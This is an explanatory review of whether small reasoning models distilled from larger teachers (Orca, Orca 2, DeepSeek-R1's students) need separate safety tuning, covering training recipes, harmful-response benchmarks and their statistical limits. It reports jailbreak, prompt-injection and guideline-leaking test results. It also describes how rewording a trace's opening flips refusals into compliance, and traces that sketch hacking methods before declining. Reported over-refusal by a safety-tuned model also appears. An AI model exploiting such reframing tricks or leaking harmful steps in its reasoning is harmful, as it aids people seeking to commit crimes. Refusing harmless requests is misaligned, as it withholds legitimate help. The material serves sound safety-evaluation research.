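# Whether small models distilled for reasoning need separate safety tuning

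## Distillation, safety tuning and how harmful output is measured

Distillation means training a smaller language model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and several small models distilled from it, developers have used distillation mainly to make small reasoning models. The teacher writes out its working on a problem, and the student learns to produce similar text. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, call this the standard recipe for capable small models.

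Most of the text used to distill small reasoning models concerns mathematics, code and science. Little of it shows a model refusing a harmful request, and developers have released many of the resulting student models without later training them to refuse. Whether these students need safety tuning (any training meant to make a model refuse or safely handle harmful requests) has been an open question since 2023, when Microsoft distilled its Orca model from GPT-4 without the usual reinforcement learning from human feedback.

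### How a student learns from a teacher's reasoning

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) began by trying 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science, and kept the best one or two in each subject. They then used a language model to pick the hardest programming questions, and the mathematics and science questions that drew the longest answers.

Next, the teacher writes a reasoning trace (the step-by-step text that precedes the final answer) and then an answer for each question. Guha and colleagues sampled 16 responses per question, a simple way to get a much larger dataset from the same questions.

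Most developers then discard the traces that end in a wrong answer. For R1's reasoning data, DeepSeek sampled several responses to each prompt and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in all, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It also removed traces that were hard to read. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) describes giving a teacher model 1,800 economics questions and keeping the 868 traces that reached the right choice. Guha and colleagues tested filtering for correct answers and found no significant gain, so they skipped it. None of these filters check whether a trace is harmful.

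Last comes the training itself. The student's weights change so that each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the teacher's text becomes more probable. For a question $s$ and a teacher's response $u_1, \dots, u_J$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{J} \log p(u_j \mid s, u_{<j}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the student gives to token $u_j$ after the question and all the earlier tokens. There are a lot of these tokens. Boizard and colleagues put reasoning traces at 5 to 20 times the length of ordinary training answers, and the mathematics samples in DeepSeek's set average about 6,100 tokens each. No term in the formula protects anything the student could do before. If the starting model (the student as it was before distillation) had a habit of refusing harmful requests, that habit survives only as far as the new weights happen to leave it alone.

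The final OpenThoughts dataset holds 850,000 mathematics, 250,000 code and 100,000 science examples. The benchmarks that guided its design cover the same three subjects, so the process would not have revealed a change in the student's refusals. The distillation focused purely on capability. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, already had post-training from its developer, Alibaba, which complicates any later claim that the student had no safety tuning.

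Training text is on-policy if the student generated it and off-policy if another model or a person wrote it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that a student trained only on the teacher's text is never exposed to its own mistakes during training, although they do occur in use. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher's probabilities are used to grade it. The recipe above uses only off-policy data.

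### Where safety tuning normally sits

After its initial training on web text, a language model is called a base model. It continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through further stages, together called post-training. Safety tuning is part of post-training, but its place in the sequence varies.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. It trains the model to reproduce example answers, using the same next-token loss as above. Distillation on reasoning traces is therefore a form of SFT. SFT can also serve as safety tuning if some of the examples pair harmful requests with refusals.

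Preference tuning teaches a model which of two answers is better. In its original form, RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The language model then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Since the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, a model that chases its scores too hard ends up with text that scores well and is bad. The usual guard is a penalty for drifting from the model that entered the stage:

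$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The KL divergence measures how much their output probabilities differ, and a larger $\beta$ keeps them closer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a simpler method with the same objective. *AlphaPO* (2025) explains that DPO needs no separate reward model and that its loss raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, each measured against the reference model.

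*OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as replacing the reward model with a fixed rule. A program checks whether a mathematics result is right or code passes its tests, and only answers that pass earn a reward. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that Mellum 2's training ended with RLVR and left out RLHF because every available prompt could be checked this way. A program can rarely determine whether a reply to a dangerous question is acceptable, so RLVR on mathematics and code does not directly teach a model how to answer such questions. A theorem gives conditions under which RLVR leaves safety intact. Lambert reports that many reasoning runs have dropped the drift penalty, partly because a correctness check is harder to game than a reward model.

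Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) openly documented their pipeline in *Tülu 3*, training base models from Meta with SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. Safety and related refusal prompts made up 110,983 of the 939,344 prompts in the SFT data, nearly 12%, and the DPO data included more of them. RLVR covered only mathematics and precise instruction-following. The average score on six safety tests, where higher is safer, changed as follows:

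| Model size | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 70 billion | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| 405 billion | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

At every model size, safety scores were highest right after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and preference tuning then lowered them. The finished 8-billion-parameter model still scored about ten points higher than Meta's assistant version of the same base model, which scored 75.2.

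### Need, order and method

"Do distilled models need RLHF to be safe?" is really three questions, and people can reasonably answer them differently.

One question is whether the student model needs safety training from any source. Skipping a separate safety-tuning step doesn't guarantee that the student has had none, because the starting model may already have had some and the teacher's answers may include refusals.

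Another question is when to do safety tuning. If the starting model already refused harmful requests, its earlier tuning may be enough, unless reasoning training weakens those refusals. In that case, safety tuning has to come after reasoning training, or at least alongside it.

Even if safety tuning is necessary and must come last, a developer can do it with SFT or DPO, without training a reward model.

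The Tülu 3 scores are evidence against the strong view that safety training must come last and must use RLHF. They aren't conclusive for distilled models, because Tülu 3's RLVR stage was small, on the order of 10,000 prompts by Lambert's account, and its DPO stage included safety prompts. Fine-tuning on a million long traces with no refusals is a much larger intervention.

RLHF and safety tuning are separate, so a model can finish its training with RLHF and learn little about harm from it. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an eight-stage recipe that ends in RLHF, whose stated purpose is to improve open-ended answers that no program can check.

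### Measuring harmful output

Most of the evidence on these questions is a harmful-response rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. Many papers call this the attack success rate, even when the "attack" is a plain question with no trick. Measuring it requires a set of prompts, a judge model that scores the answers, and a threshold for what counts as harmful.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) measures harmful output in a typical way. It uses SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests spread evenly over 44 categories, including insults, terrorism and unqualified medical advice. A 7-billion-parameter model, which the benchmark's makers fine-tuned on 2,640 answers with human labels, judges whether each answer fulfills the request. The rate of harmful output is the share of the 440 requests fulfilled.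 The judge's agreement with human labels, corrected for chance, was 81%, which is good but leaves room for errors of a few points in any rate.

Four other benchmarks come up often in this literature:

- StrongREJECT has 313 forbidden requests and an evaluator that grades how useful the answer would be to someone with bad intentions.
- HarmBench is a standard set of harmful behaviours, built for comparing automated attacks and the defences against them.
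- ToxiGen consists of machine-written statements about minority groups, some toxic and some benign. It tests for hateful language, so a good score says little about whether a model will explain how to make a bomb.
- XSTest asks harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and contrasts them with truly unsafe ones.

XSTest measures over-refusal, which is when a model refuses a harmless request because it looks harmful. Fraser and colleagues point out that a model that refused everything would score perfectly on any safety benchmark but be useless. A low harmful-response rate reported without an over-refusal figure could come from good safety tuning or from a model that refuses everything.

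*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes the StrongREJECT evaluator as giving each answer a score from 0 to 1, based on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing the answer was. To turn such scores into a rate, a researcher has to choose a cut-off, and that choice deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because moving the cut-off changes the rate even when the output stays the same. In the paper's set-up, the evaluator also receives only the final answer, so a model that spelled out a dangerous method in its reasoning trace and then declined would be rated safe. DeepSeek's own safety reward model, by contrast, scored the trace and the answer together.

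Small prompt sets are also a problem, especially when a test finds no harmful answers. If a model answers harmfully with probability $p$, independently on each prompt, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.06$ and $n = 50$, that is about 4.5%. A perfect score on 50 prompts therefore cannot rule out a true rate just under 6% by the usual 95% standard. With 313 prompts, the size of StrongREJECT, the highest rate that cannot be ruled out falls to about 1%. (Three divided by the number of prompts gives a good estimate of this limit.) These limits apply only to requests like the ones in the test.

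### How much the scores move by themselves

Fraser and colleagues set out to study how fine-tuning damages safety but first ran into problems with the measurements. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on each of two general-purpose instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, after removing safety-related questions. They trained for five passes through the data in each run and repeated each run with five random seeds, changing nothing else. Including some extra control runs, this produced 150 saved models.

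Harmfulness rose well above the starting model's level for every pairing of model and dataset here, but the size of the increase depended partly on chance. In the most extreme case, Llama fine-tuned on Dolly for four passes scored 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, a gap of about 40 answers out of 440. Repeated tests of the same model also gave different scores whenever its answers involved random sampling, as they do in ordinary use. Given the same request for abuse aimed at Asian students, one model rebuked the user on one attempt and produced the abuse on another.

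Reasoning models add a source of variation because their reasoning traces differ from sample to sample. Yamaguchi and colleagues drew five traces for each of 1,946 prompts, and five final answers for each trace. On some prompts, the model complied after about half the traces and refused after the rest, but the outcome hardly varied among answers drawn from the same trace. If a test samples only one response to such a prompt, its result therefore depends largely on which trace the model generated.

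The rates are still useful for detecting large changes. A rise from near zero to one half is far larger than the noise that Fraser and colleagues found. But a difference of four or five points between two safety methods, each trained and tested once, is weak evidence that either is better.

In the control runs, Llama answered the Dolly and Alpaca questions itself and was then fine-tuned on its own answers. It ended up much less harmful than after training on the original answers to the same questions, which suggests that the damage comes mainly from the unfamiliar text rather than from updating the weights. This matters for distillation because reasoning traces from a much larger teacher are a large amount of unfamiliar text. However, the experiments used small models and short general-purpose answers, so applying the result to long reasoning traces is an extrapolation.

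Even a precise rate of harmful responses is little evidence of what distillation did unless the starting model is measured too. Suppose a distilled student answers 40% of harmful requests. If its starting model answered 38%, distillation changed almost nothing, and the student is unsafe because the starting model already was. If the starting model answered 2%, distillation removed refusals that the starting model had. Only the second case is evidence that reasoning training undoes safety tuning. Both models also have to be tested with the same prompts, judge, threshold and sampling settings, since changing any of these can change the rate.

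## Orca and Orca 2: distilled from GPT-4 without RLHF

In June 2023, Microsoft researchers described Orca, a 13-billion-parameter student model that learned to reason from written explanations by GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Orca was trained without RLHF, starting from LLaMA, a base model from Meta. If it declined harmful requests, it almost certainly learned to do so from the answers it was trained on. The source of any refusals is therefore easier to identify in Orca and its successor, Orca 2, than in students whose starting model could already refuse.

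Orca and Orca 2 also come from an earlier style of distillation. Orca's training examples averaged at most about 760 tokens, including the question, which is about an eighth of the length of the mathematics samples in DeepSeek's later set. Any damage that very long reasoning traces do to a model's refusals would not show up in the Orca models.

### Training on explanations

Orca was partly a reply to *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), in which Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned small models on ChatGPT's outputs. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but on benchmarks the models improved only at tasks that the training data covered heavily. They had copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its accuracy.

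In *Orca*, Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues (2023) argued that richer and more varied data could close much of the gap. They sampled 5 million questions from FLAN-v2, a public collection of academic tasks that includes math word problems, common-sense reasoning and science questions. They added one of 16 system messages (standing instructions that come before the user's request) to each question. Most of these messages asked for detail or for justified steps. ChatGPT answered all the questions, and GPT-4 answered 1 million of them.

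Orca trained on ChatGPT's answers for four passes and then on GPT-4's for four more. ChatGPT's answers came first because they were shorter, easier to imitate and much cheaper to collect. The method worked well for reasoning. Orca averaged 49.7% on Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, against 48.9% for ChatGPT and 23.3% for Vicuna, an earlier model trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared.

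Very little in this recipe concerns safety. Mukherjee and colleagues mention that system messages can carry safety rules, such as a ban on offensive content, but none of the 16 system messages they used contains such a rule. Few FLAN-v2 questions are likely to ask for help with something harmful. The one explicit safeguard was the content filters in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which the company used to collect the answers.

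Student models copy style easily, and a refusal is partly a matter of style. But if, as the critique of imitation holds, a student improves only where its data has good coverage, a million well-explained science answers may teach it very little about how to respond to a request for a bomb recipe.

### Two limited tests of Orca

Mukherjee and colleagues rightly called their safety evaluation limited. One part used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, with 684 questions, such as which blood type makes the best chief executives, that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Orca scored well above Vicuna but below ChatGPT and GPT-4. The test measures truthfulness, so a model could answer every question correctly and still write instructions for a weapon.

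In the other part, which was closer to the question, the researchers gave each model a group of ToxiGen statements about one of 13 minority groups and had it continue with similar sentences. HateBERT, an off-the-shelf hate-speech detector, then estimated the probability that the continuation was toxic. After toxic prompts, Orca produced less toxic text than Vicuna. After neutral prompts, Orca's text was less toxic than Vicuna's or ChatGPT's and about level with GPT-4's. The paper gives these results as charts and compares Orca with its two teachers only on the neutral prompts, the easier half of the test.

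Mukherjee and colleagues credited Orca's relative safety to GPT-4's alignment and the Azure filters. This is an early statement of the inheritance hypothesis, the idea that a student can acquire safe behaviour from a safety-tuned teacher without safety training of its own. In their chart captions, they present it as an explanation of the results, but in their limitations section they only suggest it and call for detailed studies. *Lion* (2023), a paper on another student of ChatGPT, makes the same claim with less hedging, saying that the student learns to avoid undesired behaviour by imitating ChatGPT, without human feedback.

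Orca's comparison with Vicuna is weak support for this. Vicuna also started from LLaMA and had a safety-tuned teacher, ChatGPT, so it should have benefited too if an aligned teacher were enough. Something else must account for the gap, perhaps GPT-4's answers, the filters or the far larger dataset, and the experiment can't separate them. Format may also matter. In one published example, Vicuna commented on the sentences instead of continuing them, so the detector was sometimes scoring different kinds of text.

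### Orca 2 against a model with RLHF

Orca 2 followed in November 2023, with 7 and 13 billion parameter versions, and this time the developers compared it directly with a model that had RLHF. In *Orca 2*, Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues (2023) started from Meta's LLaMA-2 base models. They trained them first on FLAN-v2's original answers, then on the 5 million ChatGPT answers from Orca, and finally on Orca's 1 million GPT-4 answers plus about 817,000 new examples.

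The new examples were meant to teach the student to choose a suitable strategy for each problem. The researchers gave GPT-4 detailed instructions on how to approach a task, then deleted those instructions from the training example, a step they called prompt erasing. For most of the new data, they replaced the instructions with a generic message that described Orca as "helpful and harmless" and told it to follow ethical guidelines. The tasks accompanying that message were still ordinary: about 602,000 questions from FLAN-v2, 160,000 mathematics problems, 55,000 examples with worked demonstrations, and 2,000 synthetic conversations between doctors and patients. According to Microsoft's model card, Azure's content filters screened all the synthetic data, and the model was not trained with RLHF or DPO.

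The comparison model was LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, Meta's assistant version of the same base model. Unlike Orca 2, it was trained with RLHF for safety. Orca 2 reasoned much better, scoring 59% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 25% for LLaMA-2-Chat-13B.

For the safety comparison, Mitra and colleagues used an automated method from elsewhere in Microsoft, described in *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023). One language model plays a user and follows a script that steers the conversation towards a type of harm, and the model under test replies. Another language model then grades the conversation against guidelines that experts wrote for that harm. For example, it may rate severity from 1 to 10, with scores of 7 or more counting as defects. The defect rate, a kind of harmful-response rate, is the share of conversations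 that count as defects.

| Test | Orca-2-13B | LLaMA-2-Chat-13B |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful content** | | |
| Violent | 13.47% | 0.17% |
| Hateful | 2.26% | 0.83% |
| Sexual | 0.60% | 0.00% |
| **Reproducing copyrighted text** | | |
| Songs | 18.47% | 16.84% |
| Books | 21.85% | 15.49% |
| News | 21.48% | 18.18% |
| **Jailbreaks** | | |
| Adult content | 4.55% | 1.00% |
| Illegal persuasion | 7.58% | 6.00% |
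| Leaking guidelines | 24.24% | 70.00% |

Lower scores are better on all nine tests. LLaMA-2-Chat did better on eight of them, but most of the gaps are modest. The gap on violent content is far larger than the others.

These tables don't give sample sizes, but the percentages hint at them. Orca 2's jailbreak rates fit 3, 5 and 16 conversations out of 66, and LLaMA-2-Chat's fit 1, 6 and 70 out of 100, though multiples of those numbers would fit too. With samples that small, the gap on adult content could easily be chance, and the gap on illegal persuasion could be chance even with three times as many conversations. The gaps on violent content and leaking guidelines are too large to be chance.

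The model with RLHF did far worse than Orca 2 on leaking guidelines, a test in which an attacker tries to extract instructions that the model should keep private. Mitra and colleagues don't explain why. Orca 2's training contained almost no conversations, so it may have kept the instructions private only because it handled persistent questioning badly. Meta's RLHF evidently did not protect against every kind of misuse. It also seems to have done little about copyright, since both models reproduced protected text in roughly a fifth or a sixth of conversations.

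### Did Orca 2 inherit safety from its teachers?

Mitra and colleagues suggested that inheritance kept a model without RLHF from doing worse on the harmful-content and jailbreak tests, and that a flaw in the metric made it look as bad as it did.

The Orca 2 paper hypothesizes that the model "might have learned some aspects" of safety from its training examples, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had been through safety tuning and filters had screened the data. These are two different mechanisms. A student can learn to refuse by seeing its teacher refuse. A filter only keeps harmful text out of the training data, and if it also blocks harmful requests, it removes the cases where the teacher would have shown how to decline. Stricter screening could then leave the student with fewer refusals to imitate.

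The low rates for hateful and sexual content are compatible with inheritance but aren't strong evidence for it, because nobody ran the LLaMA-2 base model through the same conversations. Sexual content may be hard to elicit with these scripts. In Magooda and colleagues' own trial of the method, three unnamed models all scored between 1.3% and 1.5% on it.

The violent-content rate is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, unless the teachers also did poorly on this test. ChatGPT and GPT-4 appear in many of the paper's other comparisons but not in these tables. We therefore can't tell whether GPT-4 would also have scored 13%, making Orca 2 a faithful copy of its teacher, or would have scored near zero, meaning that most of its restraint on violence failed to transfer.

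*Do-Not-Answer* (2023) compares a student model with its teacher, though the student is Vicuna instead of Orca. Three people judged six models' answers to 939 requests that a responsible model should decline. Vicuna gave 52 harmful answers (5.5%), nearly four times as many as its teacher, ChatGPT, which gave 14. GPT-4 gave 23 and LLaMA-2 gave only 3. Half of Vicuna's harmful answers involved leaking or guessing at information about people or organisations.

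That looks like partial inheritance, but again there is no score for the untrained starting model. Also, Vicuna's data came from real conversations, which probably included more refusals than Orca's academic questions did. Later work on Qwen3's small models tested more directly whether a teacher's refusals pass to its student.

### Did the metric punish arguing back?

In the categories with large gaps, such as violence, Mitra and colleagues found that Orca 2 more often argued against a harmful view, while models with RLHF more often declined to respond. The metric counted arguing as a defect and gave better scores for declining. If a user praises political violence and the model explains why it is wrong, most people would call that a good answer.

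This could well explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain nearly all of it. About 99% of Orca 2's defects for violent content would have to be harmless arguments of this kind to bring its rate down to LLaMA-2-Chat's. If half were, the remaining rate would be about 6.7%, still about 40 times LLaMA-2-Chat's. Mitra and colleagues give no count or example of such cases, so the true share is unknown.

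The hate results also cast doubt on this explanation. Arguing back is a natural response to a bigoted remark, so if the metric counted it as a defect, Orca 2 should have done badly on hate too. Yet the gap was only 1.4 points on hate, compared with 13.3 on violence. The guidelines may have differed, since experts write a separate set for each harm. A grader could count any description of violence as a defect while exempting text that condemns a slur. The explanation would then fit the hate results, but this needs checking against the guidelines and transcripts.

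The other half of the complaint, that a model can score better on the metric by refusing too much, has better evidence. Mitra and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-Chat declined some items in ordinary benchmarks, including a sentence-completion test where it cited safety concerns, sometimes wrongly. The safety tables show near-zero rates of harmful content for LLaMA-2-Chat but include no test for over-refusal.

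Orca 2 was also better than LLaMA-2-Chat at recognising hateful language, although it produced more hateful content in conversation. Asked to rate ToxiGen statements, the 13-billion-parameter version correctly labelled 77% of toxic statements and 78% of neutral ones, compared with 53% and 63% for LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. RLHF therefore doesn't seem to have given LLaMA-2-Chat a better understanding of what is hateful. The models more likely differ in how they respond to harmful requests, and a student that learns mainly from reasoning tasks gets little practice in responding to them.

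### What the comparison leaves open

Orca 2 and LLaMA-2-Chat share a base model, which rules out one confounder, but nearly everything about their later training differs, including the examples, their source, the balance of reasoning and conversation, and the use of RLHF. LLaMA-2-Chat also had supervised instruction tuning, which may account for much of its safer behavior. The Tülu 3 results make this a serious possibility, because safety scores there were highest right after SFT.

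A fairer test would have compared Orca 2 with two safety-tuned versions of it, one using SFT and one using RLHF. Without those versions, the table can suggest that Orca 2 needed something more, at least on violence, but it can't show that it needed RLHF specifically. An easier control would have been WizardLM-13B, a student model built on the same LLaMA-2 base, which appears in the paper's reasoning tests but not in these tables.

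The grading is another weak point. In Magooda and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 both simulated the user and graded the conversations. If Mitra and colleagues kept that arrangement, Orca 2 was graded by one of its teachers. Magooda and colleagues also report that GPT-4 could grade the same conversation differently when run again, and that it sometimes cited passages that were not there. They compared its scores with people's on a different task, judging whether an answer was supported by its source, and the scores matched on a five-point scale in 60% of 266 cases. They advise treating defect rates as relative measures and as a lower bound on real harm. The method also sets its own system message, so the tables do not show how Orca 2 behaves with the "helpful and harmless" message from its training.

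Both Orca papers restrict the models to research, warn against using them in applications without further analysis of potential harm, and call for detailed studies to quantify the risks. Microsoft's Hugging Face page for the model, *Orca-2-13b* (2023), lists a research licence. Microsoft's announcement page, *Orca 2*, invited outside work on evaluating and aligning small models. Mitra and colleagues expected that the techniques they had used for reasoning could also teach safety, and that RLHF might improve it further. They did not try this, but Microsoft later included safety examples in the reasoning data for Phi-4-reasoning.

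## DeepSeek-R1's distilled models

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which has 671 billion parameters, along with six smaller reasoning models that have 1.5 to 70 billion. Like Orca, the six learned by supervised fine-tuning alone, but their training examples were about seven times as long on average. Unlike Orca, which started from a base model that didn't refuse harmful requests, one of the six started from a model that could already refuse them, so researchers can use it to test whether distillation removes refusals.

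### SFT and nothing after it

DeepSeek fine-tuned every distilled model on the same 804,745 examples, for two to three passes. Mathematics makes up 49% of the examples and code 26%, with about 10,000 examples each for science and logic. The other 22% are general examples, which *DeepSeek-R1* describes as creative writing, open-ended questions, role-play and similar tasks. Some of these came from the training set of DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier chat model. The paper mentions no safety examples, although V3's data may well have included some refusals.

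The students probably missed most of their teacher's safety training too. R1's own training ended with a reinforcement learning stage that rewarded harmless answers. According to the paper's method section, DeepSeek collected the 800,000 examples before that stage and sampled the reasoning traces from an intermediate version of R1, which had so far practised mainly on problems with checkable answers. (Elsewhere the paper simply calls the teacher DeepSeek-R1.)

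DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the distilled models, although it wrote that doing so "could substantially boost model performance". Its main goal was "to demonstrate the effectiveness of the distillation technique", and it left reinforcement learning "to the broader research community". The explanation is entirely about performance and doesn't mention safety.

The 7-billion-parameter distilled model solved 55.5% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9.3%. DeepSeek reported the distilled models' scores on five benchmarks, all in mathematics, science or code, so outside researchers had to test how the models handled harmful requests.

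### Five base models and one chat model

DeepSeek's paper gives these starting models:

| Student | Starting model | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Base |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base |
| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Base |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Base |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Base |
| Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Chat |

"Instruct" marks an assistant version of a model, whose post-training normally includes some safety tuning. Only the largest student started from one.

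Other papers disagree with DeepSeek about which models it started from. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a study from the telecoms company China Unicom, lists Instruct versions as the starting point for all six. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture of chat and base models, but names Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 3.3 as the origin of the largest student. Yamaguchi and colleagues agree with DeepSeek about the two students they tested. DeepSeek's account should settle the matter, because DeepSeek trained the models and gives the same list in two places, once with the learning rate it used for each.

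This matters because a student can only lose refusals that its starting model had. Let $h_S$ be the student's harmful-response rate, $h_B$ the rate of its base model, and $h_I$ the rate of the Instruct version built on the same base. Then

$$h_S - h_I = (h_S - h_B) + (h_B - h_I).$$

The first bracket is the effect of distillation on a student that started from the base model. The second is the benefit of the Instruct version's post-training, which the student never received. Comparing the student with the Instruct version measures only the sum of the two. Suppose the base model answers 60% of harmful requests, the Instruct version 5% and the student 30%. The student is 25 points worse than the Instruct version, even though distillation halved the base model's rate of harmful responses.

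The comparison can still help a company choose between the two models for a product, but it can't show that distillation removed any safety tuning. Only the 70-billion-parameter distilled model can be used to test that, because it started from the Instruct version.

### How the smaller students learned to refuse

The students that started from base models refuse some harmful requests, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found a clue to where they learned this. They looked at prompts that the Llama 8B student sometimes refused and sometimes answered, depending on its reasoning trace. They fixed the first sentence of the trace, had the model write the rest 15 times, and scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

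One prompt asked for instructions on identity theft and using stolen credit cards. When the reasoning trace opened with "Okay, so someone is asking me how to" commit the crime, the model refused every time. When it opened with "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how someone might" commit it, the model scored 0.98 on average. The Qwen 7B student scored 0.13 with the first opening and 1.00 with the second.

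These two students started from base models made by different companies, so the pattern they share probably comes from their common training data. Yamaguchi and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation. They tested the transfer in only one direction, using prompts they had chosen because the trace determined the outcome.

The compliant opening also resembles a mathematics trace. A worked example in DeepSeek's paper begins "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem". The students may comply when the first sentence frames a crime as a problem to solve, as most of their training examples would encourage. But an opening in the experiment that began "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how to educate someone" fits this explanation badly. After it, the Llama student mostly refused, with an average of 0.18, while the Qwen student scored 0.58.

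If the training data taught these refusals, distillation made the smaller student models somewhat safer than their base models, at least on some prompts. They would have inherited this safety only weakly, since a slight change of wording in the reasoning trace can undo it.

### The 70B student against Llama 3.3

In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the 70B student and Llama 3.3 through the same tests, a comparison that can show whether distillation made the model less safe. GPT-4o judged the responses. In the first three tests below, an answer counts as safe only if it contains nothing that helps with the malicious request. In the phishing test, the model tries to trick a simulated victim over several turns, and a conversation counts as safe only if the model never attacks.

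| Test | Prompts | Llama 3.3: safe | 70B student: safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench (breaches of laws and company policies) | 5,694 | 52.9% | 46.0% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 377 | 27.1% | 22.3% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 500 | 70.4% | 43.2% |
| Spear phishing | 200 | 4.0% | 0.0% |

The distilled model was less safe than Llama 3.3 on all four tests. With only 377 prompts, the gap on cyberattacks could be due to chance, but the gaps on AIR-Bench and the code interpreter test are too large for that. The phishing test is weak evidence about the effect of distillation, because Llama 3.3 already attacked in 192 of 200 conversations.

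How much of the student's harmful behaviour came from distillation depends on the test. On AIR-Bench, Llama 3.3 answered 47% of the prompts unsafely and the student 54%, so most of the unsafe behaviour was present before distillation. On the code interpreter test, distillation nearly doubled the share of unsafe answers, from 30% to 57%.

The distilled model did worse than both Llama 3.3 and the full R1 on AIR-Bench and the code interpreter test, so it didn't simply end up with R1's level of safety.

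Within AIR-Bench, the student lost more than 20 points in several categories, including security risks and what the benchmark calls operational misuses, but it was 11 points safer than Llama 3.3 on hate and toxicity. Jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals, succeeded less often against the student (74.6%) than against Llama 3.3 (82.1%). These jailbreak results contradict Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that distillation reduced safety "consistently in all the safety tests".

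By contrast, the success rate of prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions that conflict with the ones the model should follow, rose from 25% to 39%. The whole increase came from instructions placed directly in the user's message, and the rate for instructions hidden in other material did not change.

The distilled model fully answered 94.8% of the 250 harmless XSTest questions, slightly fewer than Llama 3.3's 96.8%, so it did not lose safety by becoming more willing to answer everything. The difference is five questions and may be chance. It wrongly declined, for example, a question about Harry Potter's criminal history on the grounds that it had no access to internal company information.

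Zhou and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning weakened Llama 3.3's safety tuning. This is plausible, but distillation also made the model write a long trace before each answer, and the trace itself could lead to more harmful answers. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 on the same questions with short answers would help separate the two explanations. Zhou and colleagues also recommend further safety tuning after reasoning distillation, but they don't test any. Their results support the view that the distilled model needs more safety tuning, but give no reason to prefer RLHF over SFT.

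Li and colleagues later tested 32 open models and concluded that simple distillation for reasoning generally makes models less safe than their starting models.

### Harm in the trace, and worse harm in the answer

Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the student's traces separately from its final answers. The traces were less safe on every test they checked:

| Test | Safe answers | Safe traces |
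|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 46.0% | 40.4% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 22.3% | 20.2% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 43.2% | 35.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.7% | 15.3% |

An evaluator that scores only the final answer, as StrongREJECT did in Yamaguchi and colleagues' set-up, would not detect this difference, which is more than 13 points on jailbreaks.

In some cases the model worked out a harmful method in its trace before declining. Asked how to break into the United Nations' networks, an R1 model discussed phishing and going through a contractor with access, noted that this was illegal, and then gave a one-line refusal as its final answer. In milder cases the model identified the risk early and considered a safer version of the task, mentioning some relevant but general information along the way. Treating both kinds as unsafe is strict, but the first does expose harmful information, because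 anyone who runs an open model can read its traces.

Unsafe answers also differ in how helpful they are. Zhou and colleagues took AIR-Bench questions that both models had answered unsafely and scored the answers with two reward models trained to predict how helpful people would find a response. The student's answers scored higher. Because the comparison included only these shared failures, how often each model refused did not affect the result.

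Reward models often give higher scores to long, well-organised answers, and the paper describes the reasoning models' answers as more detailed and structured. Some of that detail would help a criminal, but some may only look helpful. Gudibande and colleagues' crowd workers made a similar mistake when they rated confident imitations of ChatGPT as highly as the original. Experts would have to check the distilled model's instructions to know whether they work better.

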